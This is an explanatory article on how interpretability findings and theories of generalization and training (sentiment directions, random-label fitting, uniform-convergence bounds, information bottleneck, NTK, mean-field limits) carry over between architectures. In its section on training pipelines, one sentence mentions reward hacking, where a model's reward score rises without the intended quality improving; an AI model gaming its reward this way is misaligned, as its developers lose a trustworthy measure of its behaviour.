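# How well findings about neural networks survive changes of architecture and training

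## What can carry over between kinds of network

Research on the inside of neural networks examines particular trained networks, such as one image classifier or one language model, and those networks soon go out of use. In the mid-2010s much of this work concerned image classifiers. Researchers then turned to language models, which learn by predicting text, and more recently to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and to agents, which work through many steps with software tools. Each change raises the question of which earlier findings still hold. This question has had little general treatment, and Trott (2025) argued in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model extends to another.

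### Layers, filters and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, whether pixels or text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer. To set the weights, a training program compares the network's output with a target, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Engineers choose the architecture (the fixed plan of parts and connections) and the training paradigm (the kind of data and feedback). Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network carries out, so people have to investigate it afterwards.

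A convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, slides small grids of weights called filters across a picture. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, so it can respond to a vertical edge anywhere in the picture. Later layers apply filters to the maps produced by earlier ones. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus inspected the filters of the classifier AlexNet and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals.

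Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, in proportions that depend on the content at both places. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position on its own. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream h after layer ℓ is

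h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream after attention has made its addition. At any depth, then, the stream equals the encoded input plus everything that the layers have written so far. This sum lets researchers credit separate parts with separate contributions. After the last layer the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The term "transformer" covers a wider range of designs than it suggests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models that keep the general design but split the residual stream into several parallel rows, which every layer remixes. The models also compress the record of earlier tokens available to attention. An analysis that relies on the plain sum above would have to account for the remixing to work on such a model.

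### How a current model gets its training

Most companies publish only parts of their training procedure. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next token over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The developers then train it on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on long documents. For the model with 32 billion weights, these three stages took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the reasoning version. The second stage includes some written-out reasoning, so even a "base" model may already have seen much of what later makes a reasoning model.

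The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the network still predicts tokens, but now in example answers of the kind its developers want. After that comes training on preferences. In its reinforcement learning form, people or models compare pairs of answers, developers fit a second network (a reward model) to the comparisons, and the language model trains to score well with the reward model. Olmo's developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model, describes a helpfulness reward model fitted to 66,000 pairs that another DeepSeek model had judged. The developers used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

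Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the judge with a program that compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs code against tests. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and gave each answer i an advantage

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r(i) is its reward for being correct and properly formatted. Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely. The developers supplied no examples of reasoning, yet accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while the answers grew much longer. The released R1 went through a messier sequence: a few thousand example conversations, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning, then a last round that mixed checkable and preference rewards.

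A model used as an agent is given tools, memory and surrounding software, and developers now train models directly for this use. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) lists three sources of training signal: demonstrations of finished tasks, rewards based on the results of actions, and guidance from a teacher model in situations the agent has encountered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short round of fine-tuning that sets the format of tool calls, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks such as software engineering and web search. An agent's input consists largely of tool results and its own earlier steps, whereas most older experiments used short prompts.

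Some reasoning models are made by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and released them under names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These models write long chains of thought, although this process included no reinforcement learning stage. The distilled 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen base model of the same size after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Small distilled models are convenient to study, and several of the "reasoning models" in later experiments are of this kind. Those experiments provide evidence about imitation of a reasoning model, and only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a network.

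The newest training pipelines blur the distinction further. The DeepSeek-V4 developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, coding, agent work and other areas. They then train a single model to write its own answers and match the probabilities the specialists assign to them, a technique called on-policy distillation. Beam's developers use the same technique to merge two experts. In both cases, the final model gets much of its reinforcement learning indirectly, by learning to match models that were trained with it.

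### Terms for what is inside

An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that a network computes while processing an input, such as the contents of the residual stream at the word "wonderful" after the fifth layer. The possible lists form a space with one dimension per entry. A direction is a line in that space along which some property appears to vary. For example, "wonderful" might lie towards one end and "dreadful" towards the other. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents internally, often as a direction. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature should change the related behaviour.

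Single neurons, the individual entries of an activation, often respond to several unrelated things. The leading hypothesis is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A layer with a thousand neurons might hold ten thousand features along nearly perpendicular directions. But Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons acquired several meanings even though the network had enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

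A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. In an induction circuit, for instance, one attention head records which token came before each position, and another uses that record to continue a repeated phrase. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a novel, the circuit leads the model to predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs".

Three tools recur in this research. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. Steering means changing activations along a direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, one might subtract the "favourable" direction while a model writes a review and check whether the review becomes unfavourable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent each activation using a few features from a large learned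 list. It might represent the activation at one word as "legal language" plus "negation". Its training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the activation, z the list of feature strengths and D(z) the reconstruction. The second term penalises features for being active, and λ sets how heavily.

### Result, regularity, method and principle

Four things can carry over from one network to another, each independently of the others: a result, a regularity, a method and a principle. A result concerns one object, such as a particular vector in a particular model. A regularity is the claim that most models contain objects of that kind. A method is a procedure for finding them again, and a principle explains why they exist. Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, has been studied long enough to illustrate all four.

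Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small transformers, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They filled a template about a film with favourable or unfavourable words and recorded the activations at the adjective. The simplest of their five procedures subtracts the average activation for unfavourable adjectives from the average for favourable ones. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five procedures gave vectors with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In a causal test on real film reviews, erasing the direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

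The result here is a specific vector in GPT-2, and it does not carry over to separately trained networks such as Pythia. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so two training runs can encode the same property in unrelated directions. The vector might remain valid after further training of the same GPT-2, because that training would start from the existing weights. This possibility is also relevant to the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which is discussed later.

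The regularity has carried over better, though how well depends on how it is stated. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) reported a single sentiment unit in a recurrent network, an older architecture that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. That unit alone classified film reviews with 7.70% error, compared with 7.12% for all 4,096 units. The claim that sentiment varies along a line held in GPT-2, but the narrower claim that one neuron tracks sentiment did not, because the direction was spread over many neurons.

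Results from more recent models support the looser version but also show its limits. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote favourable and unfavourable accounts of 221 events, each in four tones and for four audiences, and ran the texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The average change in the models' representations from unfavourable to favourable lined up closely with a shared direction, even for events not used to find that direction (median cosine 0.953 to 0.975). For individual pairs, however, the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the change. Some of the rest must be due to differences in wording, but part of it varied systematically with tone and audience. These models therefore have a sentiment direction, but it leaves out much of how they represent sentiment.

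Du and colleagues used almost the same method, again averaging differences, but this time between matched texts. The method is easy to apply to another kind of network because it needs only activations. For the same reason, it will nearly always return a vector, whether or not the network uses it. The vector must therefore pass a separate test before one can say that the method has transferred.

A plausible principle behind the sentiment direction is that sentiment helps to predict the next words, and that layers made of weighted sums can easily read a property that lies along a line. We would then expect a sentiment direction in any capable predictor of ordinary text, whatever its architecture, but would have no reason to expect one in a network trained on chess moves. Trott makes a similar case for induction heads, whose function is closely tied to next-token prediction. Of the four, principles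 apply most widely, and the hope that understanding might protect against failures nobody has yet seen depends mainly on them. They are also the hardest to test, since a regularity can persist for some reason other than the one proposed.

### What counts as a fair recheck

A fair recheck applies the same measure to a new system, includes a causal test as well as a correlation, and states the size of the effect. By that standard, Du and colleagues confirmed that the direction exists but did not confirm its effect. They intervened only on the tone and audience structure that remained after they removed the shared direction, so their results give no figure for Llama, Mistral or Gemma to compare with the 76%.

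Trott distinguishes five senses in which parts of different networks can be the same: they can do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of weights. He then tracked attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens in all four sizes, but their position varied considerably more than their timing. Trott measured where the heads direct attention, which he notes is necessary but not sufficient to establish their function.

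The causal test matters because a probe can read information that the network never uses. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a component as 1 − (performance without it ÷ normal performance). They pair this with sufficiency, the share of performance that remains when only the component is active, and with specificity, which measures whether other behaviours also get worse. They also recommend removing random components of the same size for comparison.

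Effect sizes can shrink a great deal on new test material, even when the model stays the same. In one Pythia model, Tigges and colleagues exchanged activations along the mean-difference direction between favourable and unfavourable texts. This reversed the model's prediction in 81.8% of the template sentences but only 17.4% of real reviews. The best of their five procedures reached 100% and 53.5%, and a random direction less than 1% in either case. Describing the directions they found only as "causal" would hide differences as large as fivefold. Anyone who finds a weaker effect in a newer model needs to know how much of the drop comes from new test material.

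GPT-2 and a current reasoning model differ in size, data, architecture and training, so if a finding from GPT-2 fails to hold in the newer model, any of these differences could be the cause. The method used to test the finding may also no longer pick out the right vector. Researchers can make a narrower comparison with Olmo 3's published intermediate versions by measuring the same network before and after reinforcement learning. Repeated training runs such as Pythia's show how much two networks differ when only the random seed changes.

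## Theories of generalization since 2016

If principles carry over more widely than particular results, a theory of why trained networks work on unfamiliar data should carry over most widely. A network generalizes when its error on new examples stays close to its error on the training examples, and the difference is called the generalization gap. The image classifiers of the 2010s often had far more weights than training images, enough to memorize the answer for every image without learning anything else, yet they still classified new images well. Most theories of why this happens were developed through work on small image classifiers, and some now have evidence from language models too.

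### Capacity and random labels

Classical learning theory starts from a classifier fixed in advance. Its error on m random examples will probably be close to its true error, for the same reason that a large poll comes close to an election result. Training spoils this argument, because it picks the classifier after looking at the examples and may pick one that merely happens to suit them. The classical remedy is to require that the two errors lie close together for every classifier the method could have picked. For a list of N classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

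true error ≤ training error + √((log N + log(1/δ)) / 2m).

A longer list therefore needs more data. For infinite classes, theorists replace log N with a measure of capacity. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way with two labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best member of the class can match labels set by coin tosses. For a big enough network, either measure gives a bound above 100% error, which theorists call vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100% anyway. They could still hope that the architecture or the training method kept the effective capacity much lower than the number of weights suggested.

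In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether standard networks could fit random labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one and trained the networks without changing the settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labeled training images and 9.78% on test images, which is about chance. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Networks could also fit images of pure noise, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

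The architecture and training procedure were the same in both CIFAR10 runs, yet the generalization gap was about 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. A bound computed from the architecture and procedure alone is the same for both runs, so it must allow for the 90-point gap and cannot explain the 14-point one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same argument in reverse, reasoning that if the networks' effective class had been simple, random labels would have produced high training error.

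Explicit regularization, which discourages a network from fitting everything, did not reconcile the classical account with the evidence. Removing all of it lowered ImageNet test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With a penalty on large weights and dropout (random silencing of units), the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. However, AlexNet with the weight penalty failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests only on image data, but the argument applies to any network flexible enough to memorize arbitrary labels, including transformers.

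### Bounds that use the trained weights

The random-label test left a way out. The two runs began with the same architecture but ended with different weights, so a bound could still succeed if it depended on the weights that training had produced. Most attempts of this kind kept the classical form. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets S of size m,

for every h in H: |L(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ ε(h, m, δ),

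where H is the class of possible networks, L(h) the true error of network h and L_S(h) its error on S. The words "for every h" make this a uniform-convergence bound. In one leading version the right-hand side has, up to constants and logarithms, the form

(B · d · √w / (γ · √m)) × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖ × dist.

Here B limits the size of the inputs, d is the number of layers and w is their width. The margin γ is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class on the training data, ‖W_k‖ is the most that layer k can stretch its input, and dist measures how far the weights have moved from their random starting values. Researchers hoped that a network that memorized noise would need larger weights or have smaller margins, and so have a worse bound.

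Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that these bounds can grow with the number of training examples, m, despite the √m in the denominator. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of handwritten digits, each time until the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as m^−0.43, but the product of the layer norms grew roughly in proportion to m, the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the bounds as a whole grew as m^0.68 or faster. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts test error to about 30% of its former value and makes the bound more than six times larger. These figures come from training on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

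Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which no choice of norm can help, to address the possible objection that theorists had picked the wrong norms. Each input has a few signal dimensions and D noise dimensions, with D much larger than m, the number of training examples. The label y is +1 or −1. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and the noise part is random, with variance 32/D in each dimension. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become 2mu, and its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label.

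The classifier's score for an input is the sum of a signal term, which is always 4y, and a noise term. The classification is correct if the score has the same sign as y. For a new input, the noise term is a random number of typical size 32√(m/D), because the input's noise is independent of the noise in the training set. If D is about 1,000 times m, this typical size is around 1, so the noise very rarely outweighs the signal. For a training example, the noise term also includes the product of the example's noise with itself, which is about 32 in the direction of the correct label. The classifier has thus memorized its training noise, but this does almost no harm on new data.

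If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the signal and label, the noise term becomes about −32y and the score about −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed set is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform-convergence bound may exclude a small share of unlucky training sets, but it must exclude the same sets for all classifiers, and nearly every classifier has its own bad set. The bound must therefore allow for a gap of almost 100% between training and test error, even when H contains only classifiers that training produces and that all have tiny test error.

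Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell with more data, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that gradient descent finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but full of small irregularities around the training points. Very wide networks behave like linear models under some conditions, which makes the conjecture more plausible, but the proof covers only particular constructions. The proof also leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularization. The measured exponents come from small fully connected networks and give no direct evidence about transformers, but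 the weakness of uniform convergence as a method of proof does not depend on architecture.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck theory looks for the explanation in what a network's layers discard. The mutual information I(A;B) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. According to the theory, a good internal representation T of an input X keeps what is useful for predicting the label Y and drops the rest. Formally, it minimizes

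I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y),

where β sets how much retained detail a gain in prediction is worth.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured how much information each layer held about the input and the label during training. Their networks had only 12 binary inputs and hidden layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, so they could calculate the information over all 4,096 possible inputs. The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches, and believed that the compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. They expected the pattern to be even sharper in larger networks.

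Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the original code and obtained the same two phases. They then changed the activation function, the nonlinear step in each neuron, from tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, to ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, the compression phase disappeared. It was also absent from the ReLU layers of larger networks trained on handwritten digits.

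The cause was the method of measurement. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby calculated the information by dividing each neuron's range into 30 bins. As the weights grow during training, tanh outputs pile up at the two ends of the range, until nearly all of them fall into two bins and the neuron appears to hold only about one bit. ReLU outputs have no upper limit and keep spreading out. Without bins, a deterministic layer would generally hold infinite information about a continuous input, so the finite figure depends on bins that are not part of the network.

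Saxe and colleagues also obtained comparable compression after removing the randomness from gradient descent, and found that some networks generalized without compressing and others compressed without generalizing. Their results did support a narrower version of the idea. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the layers lost information about those inputs, but this happened while they were learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

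In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) report the two phases in language models, even though current transformers mostly use smooth relatives of ReLU and so would not be expected to show them. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through saved intermediate versions of OLMo2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and estimated how much information the activations carry about the preceding text (the input) and the following text (the output). In the models with 7 and 32 billion weights, output information rose first, then input information fell as the prediction error levelled off. The 1-billion-weight model went through the first phase but did not compress afterwards. Across 47 open models, the ratio of output information to input information correlated with benchmark performance at 0.52.

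This supports the descriptive half of the theory at a scale far beyond the original experiments. The doubts about measurement remain, because Conklin and colleagues use a smoothed form of binning. They scale each activation to unit length and spread it over a set of random reference points, with an adjustable setting for how concentrated the spread is. They can also account for at most four tokens of context, because longer phrases recur too rarely. A correlation across finished models is not enough to establish the explanatory half of the theory, that compression causes generalization. In the same comparison, information about which of two answers people prefer correlated with performance at 0.76, better than compression did. *What do your logits know?* (2026) adds an architectural reason for caution. Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, which tends to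 inhibit compression, and other researchers have found very rich information even in late layers.

### Double descent and simplicity

In double descent, a model's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit all its training data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the pattern back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model, where the mechanism is fairly clear. When the linear model has as many weights as examples, typically only one setting of the weights fits the data exactly, however contorted that fit is. When it has more weights, infinitely many settings fit exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, which tends to rely on the most informative features.

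A small norm cannot fully explain generalization, even for linear methods. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly, with and without a preprocessing step. The step raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in both image networks and transformers trained to translate. Language models never come near an exact fit during ordinary pretraining, because under the scaling laws that developers use to divide a computing budget, a model gets about 20 tokens of text for each weight and sees most of the text only once. Double descent could still matter in later stages, where developers train repeatedly on much smaller sets of examples.

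Wilson's larger argument is that neither double descent nor the random-label result required a new theory. His example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that rises steeply with the order of the term. It will draw a straight line through points that lie on a line, because the higher terms cost too much, and yet it can bend enough to pass through pure noise. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias: the model can represent almost anything, but favours simple solutions among those that fit. A bound suited to this situation has existed for decades. With probability at least 1 − δ,

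true error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2m).

This is the formula for a finite list with log N replaced by log(1/P(h)), where P(h) is a weight assigned to each possible network h before anyone sees the data. If P(h) halves with every extra bit needed to describe h, then log(1/P(h)) is roughly the length of the network's shortest description. The size of a compressed file containing the network is an upper limit on that length. The formula therefore depends on the description length of the trained network rather than on the number of possible networks.

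The bound correctly gives no guarantee for a network that has memorized random labels. Such a network must contain the labels, and 50,000 random labels in ten classes take up about 166,000 bits. With m = 50,000, the square root is then about 1.07, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. For true labels, Wilson cites a bound that guarantees, with 95% probability, at most 16.6% error on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of weights.

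Nagarajan and Kolter had pointed out a problem with this approach. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a very simple classifier with an excellent bound, but the bound applies to the altered classifier and does not explain why the original one works. The early results on language models had a severe form of this problem. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used extreme compression to give the first non-vacuous bounds for these models. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds held only for compressed variants of GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text. The 2024 paper counted tokens rather than whole documents as data points, which gave it far more data points and allowed bounds for models with 70 billion weights.

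*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound and evaluated it on Pythia models, with each weight rounded to 4 bits. This rounding alters a model much less than the earlier compression did. In a typical case from the paper, with 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, and uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give about 11, so the guarantee is loose but far from vacuous. It also improves as models grow, because their losses vary less from token to token and rounding damages them less.

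This theory has carried over to language models more successfully than the others that began with image classifiers. However, its guarantee only covers predicting the next token after contexts from the training data, not the contexts in which an agent acts. The bound shows that a compressible network will generalize, but Finzi and colleagues say plainly that their argument does not explain why training finds compressible networks. Wilson tentatively suggests that, as networks grow, simple solutions occupy a larger share of the space of weights that fit the data, so almost any search would find them.

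### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, makes that idea about volume exact. If a model has a single weight w and its loss exceeds the minimum by w², then w must lie within √ε of zero to keep the excess below ε. If the excess is w⁴, w can lie anywhere within ε^(1/4) of zero, which is a much wider range when ε is small. In general, the volume of weights with excess loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 in the first example and 1/4 in the second. In a regular statistical model with d weights, λ equals d/2. Neural networks are "singular" because many combinations of weights compute the same function, and their λ can be far smaller than d/2.

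The theory's central formula describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it on n examples. The free energy of a region of weights is approximately

F ≈ n · L + λ · log n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. The learner gives most probability to the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose that one region has a loss lower by 0.001 per example, but a learning coefficient higher by 10. The simpler region wins until n reaches about 117,000, after which the more accurate one takes over. The theory thus predicts that a learner will prefer simple solutions when data are scarce and may switch abruptly to complex ones as data accumulate.

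Researchers have applied the theory to transformers by estimating a local learning coefficient from small random changes to the current weights. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training a two-layer language transformer. Changes in the estimate divided training into stages in which the model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and later formed the induction circuit described earlier.

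Researchers dispute whether any of this explains ordinary training. The free energy formula is a theorem about a Bayesian learner with a growing number of examples. Gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point and may never reach the region the Bayesian learner would prefer. Taking more training steps is also not the same as having more data. Defenders reply that the noise in stochastic gradient descent makes it behave somewhat like Bayesian sampling, and that the coefficient changes when a network's behaviour changes. The transformer results make the coefficient credible as a measure of how complex a network is at a given moment. They give much weaker support to the claim that training reached a region because the coefficient was low there. Wilson cites an experiment that bears more directly on this claim, in which researchers drew weights at random until a draw fit the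 training data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. This suggests that volume can explain much of generalization regardless of the path training takes, but nobody could find a language model's weights by random draws.

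## Theories of large-scale training since 2018

Theories of generalization mostly try to explain why a trained network works on new data. Another group, most of them from 2018 or later, describes the training run: how far the weights move, which settings keep training stable, and how fast the error falls as models grow. These theories had a good chance of surviving a change of architecture, because gradient descent trains both convolutional networks and transformers. Engineers also had a strong reason to test them, since tuning a model with hundreds of billions of weights by trial and error is too expensive.

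### Two limits of a wide network

Theorists often simplify a large system by letting its size go to infinity. For a neural network the obvious size is the width, the number of neurons in a hidden layer. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = α(n) · [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)].

Here wᵢ is the vector of neuron i's incoming weights, aᵢ is its outgoing weight, φ is the nonlinear function, and α(n) is a scaling factor that keeps the output from growing without limit as n increases. The weights start as independent random numbers of size about 1. Theorists have studied two choices of α(n), and the network learns features in only one of the two resulting theories.

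Suppose α(n) is 1/√n. The n terms have random signs, so their sum is typically about √n, and multiplying it by α(n) gives an initial output of about 1. The error signal to each neuron is also multiplied by 1/√n, so a gradient step changes the neuron's weights by only about 1/√n. With 10,000 neurons, that is about 0.01. The output still changes by about 1 because all the small changes push it in the same direction: n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. As n approaches infinity, the change in each neuron's weights approaches zero, but the network still fits its training data.

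Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that fully connected networks of any depth follow a simple rule in this limit. With squared error, a small training step on an example x′ with label y′ changes the output for any other input x by

Δf(x) = −η · K(x, x′) · (f(x′) − y′),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how far the same changes in the weights would move both outputs. At infinite width K depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the scale of the starting weights, and it stays constant throughout training. A network with a constant kernel amounts to linear regression on a huge but fixed set of features, and mathematicians understand linear regression very well. They could now prove that gradient descent would reach a perfect fit, which had seemed out of reach for deep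 networks.

Suppose that α(n) is 1/n. The output starts near zero, and the error signal at each neuron shrinks to 1/n. Theorists compensate by multiplying the learning rate by n, so each neuron moves by about 1 and the output changes by n × (1/n) × 1 = 1. (The same remedy would fail with 1/√n, because moving every neuron by 1 would change the output by √n.) The neurons change appreciably in this limit, so the network can learn features that were absent at the start.

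Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that one can then stop following individual neurons and follow their distribution ρ, much as a physicist follows the density of a gas. Apart from a factor for the learning rate, the distribution obeys

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)).

Training adjusts each neuron's weights θ to reduce a function Ψ, which depends on the average influence of all the other neurons. Mean-field theory is named after this average. In one test, a network of 800 neurons learned to separate two clouds of points that had the same centre but different spreads, and its weights closely followed the calculated distribution. Mei and colleagues call such test cases unrealistic. They also assumed that training uses each example only once, which was unusual for image classifiers in 2018 but is close to how companies now pretrain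 language models.

### Why the kernel limit failed to describe real networks

The NTK attracted more attention at first because it covered deep networks and gave clean theorems. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) found that the theorems had little to do with width. Almost any model will behave like its linear approximation if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. The paper called this "lazy training". Convolutional image networks performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime, so lazy training was unlikely to be the reason such networks worked.

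*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) raised a more basic objection to the NTK limit for language models. Hidden features never change in this limit, so pretraining cannot improve them, and a pretrained network is no better a starting point for a new task than a random one. Yang and Hu computed the NTK limit and a feature-learning limit for Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. The names of American cities and states separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit but remained scattered essentially at random in the NTK limit.

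*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) tests whether the NTK captures most of a real network's performance. It measures how fast test error falls as the number of training images m grows. On pictures of dogs and horses, the error fell roughly as m^−0.307 for a convolutional network but only as m^−0.213 for its infinite-width NTK. At those rates, the network needs about 10 times as much data to halve its error, and the kernel about 26 times. Changing the learning rate or the optimizer within normal bounds did not close the gap.

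Vyas and colleagues used the 1/√n scaling for the network too, so it had to approach the kernel at extreme widths. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards the kernel's. The mathematical equivalence applies when the width far exceeds the number of training examples, a condition that practical networks almost never meet. The experiments cover two image tasks, but together with the argument about pretraining they make it unlikely that the NTK is a general account of how networks learn.

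### From the mean-field limit to µP

The early mean-field results mainly concerned networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu extended the idea to deep networks with Tensor Programs, a technique that expresses the whole training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, then calculates the statistics of every activation as the width goes to infinity. They let the size of the weights, their starting variance and the learning rate each vary as some power of the width, and asked which combinations give a usable limit. Every combination that keeps training stable and changes the network's output gives either a constant kernel or feature learning, but not both. The default scaling in common software gives a constant kernel, because at large widths it is stable only if the learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the width.

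*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show what goes wrong with the default. The example is a network without nonlinear functions, f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x, in which the u's start at size 1 and the v's at size 1/√n. One gradient step adds a multiple θ of each u to the matching v. The output then contains θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²)x, a sum of n positive terms, so a network ten times as wide overshoots ten times as far. Lowering the learning rate for all weights would prevent the overshoot, but the word embeddings, the weights that turn each token into numbers, would then hardly learn, because the size of their updates does not depend on width.

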